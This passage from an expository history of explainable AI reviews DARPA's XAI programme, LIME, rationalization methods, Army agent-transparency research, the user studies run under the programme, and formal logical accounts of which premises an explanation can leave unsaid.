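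Still, people can learn when to trust a system without any explanation, by tracking how often it is right. Lipton notes that if trust just means confidence in a model's performance, a sufficiently accurate model deserves it and interpretability adds nothing. DARPA's best answer is that conditions in the field often differ from those the designers planned for, and commanders may want to use a system on missions that nobody foresaw. The system's past record is then a poor guide, and the operator needs to know what its behaviour depends on. An explanation helps with this only if it still holds under the new conditions.

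### Three strategies

DARPA suggested three ways to produce explanations, without ruling out others.

**Deep explanation** changes a neural network or its training so that it learns features people can recognise, or adds a component that generates explanations. For example, researchers can find and label units in a network that respond to particular objects, or train a second network to write explanations, much as image-captioning programs write captions.

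Interpretable models, such as a short list of rules or a diagram of causes and effects, are their own explanation, so there is no separate explanation that could be inaccurate.

**Model induction** treats the original model as a black box. A program feeds it many inputs, records the outputs, and builds a simpler model that behaves roughly the same way. This works with almost any model, but the explanation describes the simpler model, not the one that made the decision.

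By November 2017 DARPA was funding eleven development teams. Gunning (2017), in an update also called *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, lists six of them under deep explanation. One slide shows an answer a user might get: the animal in the picture is a cat because it has fur, whiskers, claws and one more feature, shown as an image. Dogs also have the three named features, but viewers are unlikely to object because they can see the cat and already know how cats differ from dogs.

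### How LIME explains a prediction

DARPA's example of model induction was LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* on the premise that people will not use a model they do not trust.

Suppose a classifier reads a message and estimates the probability that it comes from a discussion of atheism rather than Christianity. To explain one estimate, LIME makes thousands of copies of the message, deleting words at random from each. It runs the classifier on every copy, then fits a simple formula to the results. The formula adds up a weight for each word present. A large weight means the classifier's estimate tends to fall when that word is missing.

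In mathematical terms, let *f* be the classifier, *x* the message and *G* the set of formulas LIME may choose from. The explanation is the formula *g* in *G* that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The first term measures how badly *g* matches the classifier near *x*:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over all the altered copies. Here *z* is a copy in the form the classifier reads, and *z′* is the same copy as a list of which words are present. The difference between the classifier's output and the formula's output is squared, then multiplied by a weight that depends on how close the copy is to the original:

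πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

*D* measures distance, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls as distance grows. A copy at distance σ counts about 37% as much as the original message would, and one at distance 2σ counts less than 2%. The formula therefore has to match the classifier closely for messages similar to the original, but not for very different ones.

The second term, Ω, penalises complexity. For text, it is zero if the formula uses at most *K* words and infinite if it uses more, so LIME never returns an explanation with more than *K* words, even if another would greatly improve the match. In practice, LIME first selects *K* words with a statistical method called lasso, then calculates their weights.

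### What the limit on words leaves out

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately left some weights out of LIME's explanations, arguing that nobody can make sense of a prediction from hundreds of weights, even if every weight is available. They suggest that the limit, *K*, could vary with how much a user can handle, but they kept it fixed, usually at 10, regardless of what the reader knows. Wallis and Shortliffe had at least tried to match their prototype's omissions to the user's expertise.

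An invented example shows how this could mislead. A classifier adds up word weights and assigns a message to a category if the total is above 0.5. One message contains six words worth 0.05 each and sixty words worth 0.01 each:

6 × 0.05 + 60 × 0.01 = 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.90

With *K* set to 6, LIME would pick out the six heavier words, but the sixty omitted words together matter more. Without the six, the total would still be 0.60 and the classifier would give the same answer, though a reader of the explanation might reasonably expect it to change.

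Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on models simple enough that they knew which features had mattered. On average, LIME found more than 90% of these features. But the models used at most ten features for any prediction, and LIME could list ten. The test therefore shows that LIME can find the right features when it can list them all, but not how well a short list represents a model that uses hundreds.

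LIME can also fail for reasons unrelated to length. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their brown tint, no list of image regions will reveal this, because the tint is everywhere. If the classifier behaves in a complicated way even for very similar inputs, a simple sum may not match its behavior. LIME can estimate how well its formula fits, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users this estimate.

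A good fit near one message doesn't show how the model handles distant ones, which is a problem for DARPA's operator. To give a broader view, Ribeiro and colleagues added a procedure that selects a few predictions to explain. The user sets a limit, such as six explanations, and the procedure looks for a set that covers as many important features as possible without repetition. Users see more of the model's behavior this way, but they still have to guess how it behaves between the examples.

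In one experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs stood in front of snow and none of the huskies did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the regions that had most influenced each prediction.

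| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students had to use common knowledge about wolves and snow to judge that snow is a bad way to recognise a wolf, because the explanation did not include that premise. An analyst looking at an unfamiliar pattern in surveillance data might have no such knowledge. The experiment also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so part of the improvement may have come from the second look.

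### Plausible stories about a system's reasoning

DARPA hoped that model induction could go further than LIME. Future programs might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. Rationalizing usually means finding good reasons for something after the fact, whatever the real reasons were. By inviting such work, DARPA accepted that an explanation could be worth having even if nobody had shown that it matched the system's actual reasoning.

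Some concession of this kind is unavoidable for black-box methods. Two models can compute the same outputs in different ways, and a program that has access only to inputs and outputs cannot distinguish them. It can describe what the outputs depend on, but any account it gives of the steps in between is a guess.

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) define a rationalization as the explanation a person would probably give for the same behaviour, and explicitly acknowledge that it need not reflect how the system really decided. They tested the idea on a program playing Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud. The researchers used 225 of the players' remarks to build a grammar that produced typical comments for each situation, and trained a neural network to translate situations and moves into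 such comments.

The network's sentences matched the right type of comment 69% to 80% of the time, depending on the map. Always choosing the most common type would have been right at most 20% of the time. People were also more satisfied with these explanations than with a program that only announced its moves or displayed numbers. But the accuracy figures measure only whether the comments fit the situation as a human player would describe it. Ehsan and colleagues note that learning programs do not learn Frogger the way people do.

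They defend the approach by pointing out that others can learn from people's explanations even though people often lack full access to their own reasons. Lipton draws the opposite lesson, noting that universities have attributed admissions decisions to virtues such as "leadership" or "originality" when the real cause was often racial or gender discrimination. A developer who trains a system to satisfy its users could, even unintentionally, train it to give similarly misleading explanations.

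The problem also affects deep explanation. For its idea of a second network that writes explanations, DARPA cited *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016). The paper contrasts two ways to explain why a program identified a bird as a western grebe. One describes the network's workings ("because filter 2 has a high activation"), and the other describes evidence in the picture ("because it has red eyes"). The researchers chose the second because it may be more useful to people who are not experts in computer vision. Red eyes may well justify the answer, but the network could have relied on something else, such as the water in the background.

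Gunning listed five things DARPA planned to measure when evaluating explanations: users' satisfaction, their mental models, their performance on a task, whether they trusted the system appropriately, and whether they could correct its errors. Asking users to predict the system's behaviour, part of testing their mental models, would expose some explanations that were plausible but misleading. But none of these measures directly compares an explanation with what the model computed.

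### The assumed trade-off

DARPA also assumed an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. The most accurate methods, such as deep learning, were often the hardest to explain, while methods that were easy to explain, such as decision trees, were less accurate. The programme would therefore fund a range of techniques and let future developers choose between them. Gunning illustrated the tension with a chart that plots types of model by accuracy and explainability. The slides call the explainability scale "notional", so the chart is not evidence that the tension exists.

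A chart like this also presents explainability as a single quantity, while Lipton argues that it covers several properties. One is whether a person can work through the whole model. Another, decomposability, is whether each input and parameter has its own meaning. A third, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, for example whether someone can prove that it will settle on a single solution. Post-hoc explanations differ from these three properties because they can be useful without revealing how the model works.

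A model can be explainable in one way but not in another. Linear models have more algorithmic transparency than neural networks. But to match a neural network's accuracy, they often need heavily processed inputs, which may mean little to a user. A neural network can work with raw data, such as the words of a text, so at least its inputs are easy to understand. Which model is more explainable therefore depends on what the user wants to know.

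Accuracy also varies with the data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one classifier on the original newsgroup messages about atheism and Christianity, and another on a version with many misleading clues removed. One such clue was the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with the subject but appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of which were about atheism.

| Training data | Accuracy on other messages from the same newsgroups | Accuracy on web pages about the same subjects |
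|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The usual test, on data from the same source as the training data, would have favored the worse classifier. Crowd workers who saw explanations were generally good at identifying the better one. In a further experiment, other workers with no training in machine learning improved the worse classifier by marking words for it to ignore. Three rounds took under 11 minutes of work in total. Here explanations helped make a model more accurate where it mattered, so accuracy and explainability did not conflict.

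DARPA was right that some accurate models are hard to explain, but a simpler model does not necessarily do worse on a given task. Gunning and Aha later wrote only that there "seems to be" a tension between accuracy and explainability, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejected the idea of a general trade-off.

### Goals that nobody can fully specify

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) offer a different reason for wanting explanations. They argue that the need arises when people cannot state completely what they want a system to do, and that opacity alone does not create it. In their example, software that prevents aircraft collisions does not have to explain itself, because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly and tested the solutions in practice. Mistakes there could be fatal, so on this view high stakes alone do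 not create a need for explanations either.

Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. A system may be unsure where a missile is, but engineers can express that uncertainty as a number and calculate with it. They cannot do the same for a requirement that nobody has written down. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations where this happens:

- A scientist wants knowledge, which has no complete definition that a program could aim for.
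- Engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might be unsafe.
- A lender wants to be fair but cannot turn every aspect of fairness into a rule.
- A system pursues a substitute for the real goal, such as lowering cholesterol without considering whether patients will take the drug.
- Two goals conflict, such as privacy and accurate prediction, and people have to weigh them case by case.

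In each situation, an explanation could reveal a problem that no test was designed to find. Lipton similarly concludes that people ask for interpretations when a model's formal objective does not match what they care about. An employer, for example, wants hiring software to be ethical and legal as well as accurate, but cannot easily express ethics as a number to maximise.

This argument fits the wolf classifier better than DARPA's does, because the students needed to discover that the model had learned the wrong task, not to decide how far to trust a model they already understood. The argument also implies that omissions are more dangerous. Designers who knew which facts would reveal a problem could test for them directly, but designers who don't know can't be sure that a shortened explanation keeps those facts. A lending model might discriminate through dozens of small weights on details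 such as postcodes and shops, and a list of its ten most heavily weighted features might include none of those details.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also question whether counting features is a good measure of how much a reader has to absorb. They propose counting "cognitive chunks", the units in which a person organises information. A doctor might treat "neurological disorder" as one unit, while someone else would need the diseases listed separately. Experts may even prefer a longer explanation that confirms what they already know. The right length also depends on the time available, because someone making a decision at a patient's bedside may have only moments, while a scientist can study a model for days.

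### What a human teammate needs to know

The US Army studied the question from the operator's side. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out what a person should know about an intelligent agent, meaning software that plans and acts towards a goal. It adapts a standard account of how people keep track of a changing situation by noticing things, understanding them and predicting what comes next. The last column below applies the paper's three levels of transparency to an invented robot that has to watch a bridge.

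| Level | What the operator learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals and proposed actions | It plans to take the river road |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | The river road is the shortest route on its map |
| 3 | The predicted outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty | It will probably arrive in 20 minutes |

Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, the operator may need only the proposed action and the predicted outcome. They would leave out the reasoning level, which most XAI research tries to provide. This can be sensible, because an operator under fire cannot study a route planner's logic. But if the robot's map is out of date, the 20-minute prediction is wrong too, and the operator would need to see the reasoning to know to check the map.

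More information also takes longer to read, so transparency can add to the operator's workload. Chen and colleagues don't expect transparency to increase trust in general, because an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. Their aim, as in DARPA's call, is appropriate trust, whereas Ehsan and colleagues hoped rationalizations would make users more trusting or satisfied.

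Barnes and colleagues report that the Army's approach did well in three sets of simulated missions, including infantry support and convoy route planning. With more transparent agents, operators accepted fewer bad plans and rejected fewer good ones. Their trust stayed the same or rose, even when the extra information revealed the agent's limitations. However, no decision affected the next, so the experiments did not test whether operators could keep up with an agent as a mission unfolded.

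Barnes and colleagues also warn against taking the idea of a human-machine "team" too literally. Human teammates can often guess what their partners know and need to hear, but software agents have great difficulty doing so and may leave out the information their operators lack. The Army's model specifies what an operator should be told, but not how to extract the reasoning from a neural network, so Barnes and colleagues look to explainable AI for a way to do that.

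## What the DARPA programme found, 2017–2021

DARPA's programme started in May 2017 and ran for four years. Eleven teams built explainable systems and tested them on users. A twelfth, based at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the US Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. Clancey joined the psychology team some forty years after finding the gaps in MYCIN's explanations, and he lists his work for it in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*.

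Five teams worked only on the analyst's problem of sorting through data, three only on the operator's problem of managing an autonomous system, and three on both. A few planned to take the user into account. According to Gunning and Aha, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to select explanations using a model of the user's beliefs, and another at the Palo Alto Research Center wanted its drone software and the user to establish common ground about which terms to use and what they meant.

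DARPA planned for the teams to test their systems on one of two shared problems in the second half of the programme. It dropped this plan because it saw more value in exploring many different problems, according to the retrospective that Gunning, Vorm and colleagues published in *Applied AI Letters*. The evaluators instead scored the design of each team's user study, including its tasks, participants and analysis. The programme therefore produced many separate experiments but no direct comparison of explanation methods.

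### A measure for each link

In the psychology team's model, an explanation shapes the user's mental model of the system, which in turn affects how well the user performs and whether they trust the system appropriately. Any of these links could fail, so each needed its own measure. In a literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), the team found that few studies had examined users' mental models directly, despite wide agreement that they were crucial.

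Hoffman and colleagues proposed these measures:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Is the explanation well made? | A checklist for researchers who did not build the system |
| Does the user feel informed? | A satisfaction questionnaire |
| Does the user understand the system? | The user's predictions, diagrams or own explanation of how it works |
| Does the user trust it when they should? | Ratings of trust and reliance, repeated during the experiment |
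| Do the user and the system work well together? | Success, errors and speed on the real task |

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues also wrote a short checklist for finding out why a user had asked for an explanation. Their later journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), covers the same material.

To test the satisfaction questionnaire, the team asked eight volunteers to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good ones scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but only marginally significant because there were so few volunteers. The bad explanations were sparse and contained errors and irrelevant details, so the test did not show whether users would give a low rating to a false explanation that was fluent and detailed.

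Measuring a mental model takes more work. One method breaks an expert's explanation into separate statements and counts how many appear in the user's own account. In one example, an expert's three sentences on cruise control contain six statements, so a user who mentions three has a mental model that is 50% complete by this measure. A user could reach 100% just by repeating the expert's words.

A quicker method is to ask people to predict what the system will do. Hoffman and colleagues advised researchers to collect a confidence rating and a reason with each prediction, and to use more than one method, because different methods can give conflicting results. In an earlier study by other researchers, people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour better.

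The teams' first evaluations, in the autumn of 2018, followed a common plan with four conditions:

- The explainable system gives its output without an explanation.
- The same system explains every output.
- The same system gives only part of each explanation.
- Users work with the best available system that was not designed to explain anything.

Comparing users' performance with and without explanations isolates the effect of the explanations. A comparison with an ordinary model is also necessary, because an explainable model may be more or less accurate, and users could end up worse off overall even if the explanations help. Researchers can study omitted steps directly by giving partial explanations, removing one element at a time to see what users fail to understand without it.

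### Predicting a game-playing agent

A group at Oregon State University ran one of the most informative series of experiments. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested 124 people, mostly students, who had never taken an AI course. The participants watched a program play a simple strategy game in which a tank sits between four quadrants and must attack something in one of them. The tank gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its friends are damaged.

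The program had learned by reinforcement learning, which means that it tried actions over many games and estimated how many points each would eventually bring. It kept a separate estimate for each of six types of reward, such as "enemy fort destroyed" and "friendly fort damaged", and added them up:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is an action, and the sum runs over the reward types *c*. The program chose the action with the highest total.

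One kind of explanation showed these estimates as bars. Suppose the program expects that attacking a large fort will earn 120 points for damage to enemies and lose 30 for harm to friends, while attacking a small fort will earn 70 and lose none. The totals are 90 and 70, so the program attacks the large fort. The bars show that it accepted some harm to its friends in return for more damage to the enemy, which the totals alone don't show.

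The other kind was a set of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the output. The researchers made them by changing one property of an object, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and recording how much each estimate shifted, with larger shifts shown as brighter spots.

Participants saw the bars, the maps, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which object the program would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation. At the end they wrote descriptions of how the program made decisions, which the researchers scored for accuracy.

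Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none (p = 0.005; chance alone would produce so large a difference about five times in a thousand). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen the bars did significantly better than those who had not, while the advantage for people who had seen the maps was only marginal.

The predictions gave a much less encouraging picture. They did not improve in any group as the session went on, and the effect of explanations varied from one decision to the next:

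| Decisions | How well participants predicted them |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75% of the group without explanations were right |
| 6, 9 and 11 | The group without explanations did best, and the group with both did worst |
| 4, 10 and 12 | Low accuracy in every group, below the 25% expected from guessing |

At decision 6, people without explanations could succeed with the simple rule that the program would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Some people who had seen both explanations tried to take everything into account and got it wrong. The group with both explanations also needed more time, even after allowing for the time that the bars and the maps each added separately. That group ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

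A person could therefore describe the program better without predicting it better. One reason may be that part of the score rewarded people for recognising that the program tried to maximise its points, which the bars show almost directly. But knowing this goal is not enough to work out which of four attacks will bring the most points. Anderson and colleagues called their explanations complete because the display included every input and output, but it left out the calculations in between.

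The bars did reveal one fault that could hardly be seen in the program's behaviour. The program expected heavy penalties for harming friends even when it was about to attack an enemy. During training it had sometimes acted at random and hit its friends, and its estimates still allowed for such accidents after the random actions had stopped. Eight participants noticed this excessive caution, all of whom had seen the bars. The bars improved these participants' understanding of the program, although most people who saw them missed the fault.

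### A complete explanation that nobody could read whole

The Oregon State group suspected that people had trouble forming a coherent picture of the program because it lacked a coherent model of the game. It could estimate how good an attack was but could not predict what would happen next. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes how the group then built a program that plans ahead. It plays a custom version of the video game StarCraft II, in which two AI players buy troops that fight in two lanes.

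Before each move, the new program builds a search tree, a branching record of possible futures. It keeps the 20 most promising actions for itself and the 10 most promising replies for its opponent, then predicts the result of every combination:

20 × 10 = 200 predicted situations

It searches one step past these situations, using fewer actions, and estimates the chance of winning from each position it reaches. Finally, it works back through the tree to find the action with the best result if the opponent replies well.

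Dodge and colleagues call the full tree a sound and complete explanation of the decision because it contains everything the program considered, but it is far too large for a person to take in. The version the group eventually tested most thoroughly showed only 5 of the 20 actions: the best two, the worst two and one from the middle. Users had to assume that there was nothing unexpected among the other 15.

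Neural networks supply the tree's predictions and its estimates of winning, but the tree does not show how the networks produce them. A user who read the whole tree could learn that the program chose an action because it estimated a 98% chance of winning, but not why it made that estimate. MYCIN's traces had a similar limit, since they displayed each rule without the medical knowledge behind it.

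To see whether the tree helped, the group compared two programs with 22 students who knew strategy games but not AI. Eleven saw explanations from the program that planned ahead, and eleven saw explanations from one that did not and so had no predicted futures to display. The researchers counted remarks about the program's reasoning that drew on the explanations:

| Type of remark | Program that plans ahead | Program that does not |
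|---|---|---|
| Reading the explanation | 23 | 7 |
| Drawing a conclusion from it | 16 | 9 |
| Reporting a flaw, or confusion | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 48 | 20 |

Ten of the eleven people in the planning group made at least one such remark, compared with five in the other group. The planning group made more use of the explanations, but they also had much more material to comment on. Remarks were counted whether or not they were correct, and the last category included people who found the explanation confusing, so the result is better evidence of engagement than of understanding.

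### Giving users a procedure

The researchers noticed that these participants had to invent a way of working through the explanations as well as make sense of the program. Those who explored however they liked had very uneven success. In AIhub's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022), Alan Fern, one of the researchers, concludes that users need a structured process.

The group adapted the after-action review, which the US Army developed in the 1970s for discussing what had happened in training and why. In their version, a facilitator explains the game and the program's goal. For each decision, the user says what should happen, watches what happens, explains why, and writes down what they learned. At the end, the user draws lessons from all the decisions together.

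Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI’s Faults with AAR/AI*, tested this procedure with 65 experienced strategy-game players who had no training in AI. Everyone saw the same explanations of two decisions and looked for the ten faults in the program's reasoning. One fault was that the program predicted two new soldiers of a certain type, although its opponent had only one building that could produce them, at a rate of one per round. In another, it gave two almost identical actions winning chances of over 99% and 0.1%.

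| | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 32 |
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (share of the ten faults found) | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision (share of reports that were real faults) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

All three differences were statistically significant, and people using the procedure were more likely to find each of the ten faults. Khanna and colleagues write that these participants were almost six times as likely to find any given fault, but this figure is an odds ratio, which overstates how much more likely they were. The average share of faults found roughly tripled.

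Even so, people using the procedure missed more than three-quarters of the faults, and most of their reports were mistaken. The conditions were favourable. The researchers had told them that the program would lose and that their job was to find problems. They had also chosen two decisions with known faults, exaggerated the faults too subtle to notice, and made sure the visible part of the tree contained all ten faults. A user of a real system would have none of these advantages, though they might have more than two hours.

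The procedure also made people spend longer on the explanations, so some or all of the benefit may have come from the extra time rather than from better questions. Despite the extra time, they did not report a significantly higher workload, but about a fifth of all participants did not answer the workload questionnaire.

The participants' notes give some idea of how they found faults. One counted nine marines in one part of the explanation and six in another. Another noticed that a damaged base had recovered its health, which the game does not allow. The explanation did not state this rule, so the participant had to know it from experience, and someone who did not know it could have missed the fault. People whose notes referred to the rules of the game, to counting or to the program's predictions tended to find more faults.

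Dodge and colleagues concluded that explaining an AI system is a kind of education. Teachers choose what to teach to suit the student and the goal, and they give students exercises as well as information. On this view, no single explanation is likely to be best for every user or decision.

### Predicting an algorithm and diagnosing a disease

The game experiments used people who knew the game but had nothing at stake. A team at Rutgers University instead tested its explanations on seven radiology residents and a medical student. *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studied a neural network that checks X-rays for pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall.

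The explanations included four X-rays from the network's training data: one in which it had correctly found the condition, one in which it had correctly ruled it out, and one of each kind of mistake. The team chose them with a method called Bayesian Teaching:

P(examples | verdict) ∝ P(verdict | examples) × P(examples)

In words, the method favours examples that would lead a learner to the same conclusion as the network. The last term can give more weight to certain kinds of example, but here it gave every allowed set of four the same weight. The learner was another program that used the network's method of classification but set its thresholds from the four examples alone. The experiment therefore had to test whether examples guaranteed to teach this program would also teach a doctor.

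Each participant diagnosed an X-ray, then saw the four examples and a saliency map of the X-ray, and finally predicted the network's diagnosis. On average they predicted 6 of 8 diagnoses correctly. The researchers had selected X-rays so that the network was wrong on half of them. A doctor who diagnosed every case perfectly and assumed the network would give the same diagnosis would have scored only 4, so the participants must have learned something about the network.

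In slides from July 2021, Turek, who managed the programme in its second half, reported that radiologists could predict the algorithm's verdict better than they could diagnose the condition. But the two tasks were not equally hard. The participants diagnosed the condition from the X-ray alone. When they predicted the algorithm's verdict, they had a map of the probability the algorithm assigned to the condition at each point in the image, and the algorithm calculated its verdict from those probabilities. Folke and colleagues also did not ask anyone to predict the verdict without explanations, so nobody knows how much the four examples contributed.

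The team then showed participants the network's verdicts and asked whether they would certify it for similar images:

| | Certified | Did not certify |
|---|---|---|
| Network was right | 46 | 18 |
| Network was wrong | 25 | 39 |

The doctors certified the network much more often when it was right, which looks like appropriate trust, but most of this pattern could reflect their own skill at reading X-rays. Their decisions depended mainly on whether they agreed with the diagnosis, and they gave agreement as a reason in 16 of the 25 cases where they certified a wrong one. Adding the four examples to the saliency map made no reliable difference.

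The explanations did seem to matter in a few cases. Some participants refused to certify the network even though it had classified the image correctly, because it had relied on the wrong part of the image or had performed badly on similar lungs. Agreement with its answer alone would not have led them to refuse. With eight participants, the study can show only that doctors sometimes reason this way.

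### The programme's own verdict

By the end of the programme, about 12,700 people had taken part in its user studies. Researchers supervised some 1,900 of them, and the other 10,800 worked through the experiments on their own, for example on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Turek drew these main lessons:

- Users prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that only give decisions.
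- Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for users to need help.
- They help more when the AI is wrong, and are especially valuable in unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation can make users perform worse.
- Results can change over time as people use a system.

Turek's slide cites an evaluation report from May 2019, halfway through the programme, so some of these lessons may rest on early experiments. The Oregon State results fit most of the lessons. Players needed no help with easy decisions, and too much information made some predictions worse. But explanations also failed on some of the hardest decisions, so people who need help with a hard decision won't always get it from an explanation.

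Gunning, Vorm and colleagues also found evidence against the trade-off between accuracy and explainability that the programme had assumed at the start. One technique, Guided Zoom, checks whether an image classifier is relying on the same kind of evidence as it did in training, and can correct its answer if it isn't. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, and by between one and two percentage points on dogs and aircraft. The software used the explanation methods internally, with no user involved, so these gains show that such methods can improve a model but not that they help people to understand it.

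The most general finding about users is that they prefer to have explanations. This has some practical value, because people may refuse to use a system they dislike, however accurate it is. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the most direct test of an explainable system may be how easily an organisation can get people to adopt it, but they add that many users may be satisfied with shallow explanations. Preference data can therefore help predict whether people will accept a system, but not whether they will notice its mistakes.

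Users' preference for an explanation over no explanation does not show that they had good reason for it. Researchers would need further tests, for example of whether people prefer faithful explanations to plausible but false ones, or whether those who like an explanation most also best predict what the system will do.

Results on trust need the same caution. Turek reports that letting users give advice to a self-driving car increased their trust significantly more than explanations alone. The added trust is good if the advice makes the car safer, as the Berkeley team also found. In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), the psychology team writes that an explanation should increase trust or satisfaction only when the system deserves it.

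The programme found no universal solution. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues compared the problem to a doctor having to explain one diagnosis to a colleague, a patient and a medical review board. They thought software that could adjust its explanations to such different audiences was still well beyond the state of the art.

DARPA asked the psychology team to turn existing theories of explanation into a computational model, then check the model against the other teams' results. This proved too ambitious, and the team produced descriptive models instead. Researchers could use these to decide what to measure, but not to calculate which steps a particular user needed or which missing premise that user would get wrong, so developers still had to test each explanation on people.

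## Formal accounts of what an explanation can leave unsaid, 2007–2026

DARPA's psychology team had hoped to calculate which steps a particular user needs to hear. Researchers in logic and robot planning have attempted this with programs that compare what the speaker knows with a formal model of what the listener seems to know, to determine what to leave out. The idea comes from studies of how people explain things to one another.

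### Why people leave steps out

In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice described several maxims that speakers normally follow. One of them, the maxim of quantity, is to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Listeners count on this, so when something is missing they assume they can work it out. In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The driver assumes the garage is open, because the remark would otherwise be useless. Speakers must judge for themselves how much the listener already knows.

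*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviewed more than 250 social science publications for findings that AI researchers could use. One finding is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the foil, and they often don't say what the foil is. Explanations are also selective, since people rarely expect to hear every cause and will accept one or two. They are social too, because speakers choose what to say based on what they think the listener believes.

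Contrastive questions can be easier to answer. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper by Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, points out that the answer only has to give the difference between the two cases. The invented lender refused an applicant with an income of 35,000 and two missed payments. If the applicant asks why a neighbour with the same income and one missed payment got a loan, the answer is the extra missed payment. If the neighbour also missed two payments but earns 40,000, the answer is the difference in income. If the lender guesses the wrong foil, its answer will be true but won't address the applicant's question.

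Miller's findings describe the explanations people offer and accept, which may differ from the ones they need. Cognitive biases affect which causes people pick, and people find statistics less satisfying than causes. Judged by what satisfies people, Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype did well to leave out its certainty factors, although a patient might want to know them.

Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020), in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, give an example of fitting an explanation to what the listener already knows. Mary, Bob and Tom share a house. One morning the floor is wet because it rained in the night and the roof has a hole. Bob knows about the hole but didn't notice the rain because he sleeps in a windowless room. Tom saw the rain but doesn't know about the hole because he has been away. Mary therefore tells Bob that it rained and tells Tom about the hole.

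Shvo and colleagues define an explanation by its effect on the listener's beliefs:

Expl(i, α, β) = [α]ᵢ (Bᵢ β ∧ ¬Bᵢ ⊥)

The statement α explains the fact β to listener *i* if, after revising their beliefs to include α, *i* believes β and does not believe a contradiction. Mary has to predict this revision from what she thinks Bob and Tom believe, so her explanations can fail if she is wrong about their beliefs.

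The definition does not require α to be true, or the listener to connect α with β in the way the speaker does. Suppose Mary is mistaken and Bob has never heard of the hole. When she tells him that it rained, he might conclude that someone left a window open. He would then believe that the floor is wet and see no contradiction, so Mary's remark would still count as an explanation, even though Bob would check the windows while the roof kept leaking.

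### Arguments with a missing premise

Logicians have an exact definition of the kind of gap that Bob has to fill. In *A Relevance-Theoretic Framework for Constructing and Deconstructing Enthymemes*, Black and Hunter (2009) treat an argument as a claim and a set of premises that entail it. The premises must not contradict each other, and none may be superfluous. An enthymeme leaves out some of the premises, and sometimes the claim.

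In their standard example, a husband tells his wife that she needs an umbrella because the weather report predicts rain. Let *r* stand for "the weather report predicts rain" and *u* for "you need an umbrella". With ⊢ for "entails" and → for "if … then", the argument looks like this:

{r} ⊬ u

{r, r → u} ⊢ u

The forecast entails that the wife needs an umbrella only with the added premise *r → u*, that she needs one if the report predicts rain. Her husband leaves her to supply that premise.

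Anthony Hunter proposed a rule for such omissions in 2007, which Mailly (2016), in *Using Enthymemes to Fill the Gap between Logical Argumentation and Revision*, restates. The speaker, *i*, gives every statement φ a number μᵢⱼ(φ) between 0 and 1, for how certain it is that the listener, *j*, shares it. The speaker then states only the premises that fall below a threshold τ:

stated premises = {φ in the argument : μᵢⱼ(φ) < τ}

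Suppose the husband gives *r* a value of 0.2, because his wife has not seen the forecast, and *r → u* a value of 0.95. With a threshold of 0.9, he mentions the forecast and leaves out the rule. With a threshold of 0.97, he states both, and with a threshold of 0.1, he just tells her to take an umbrella.

Black and Hunter suggest that anything either person has already said in the conversation could get a value of 1. For other statements, the value could be the proportion of people who have said the same thing to the speaker in earlier conversations.

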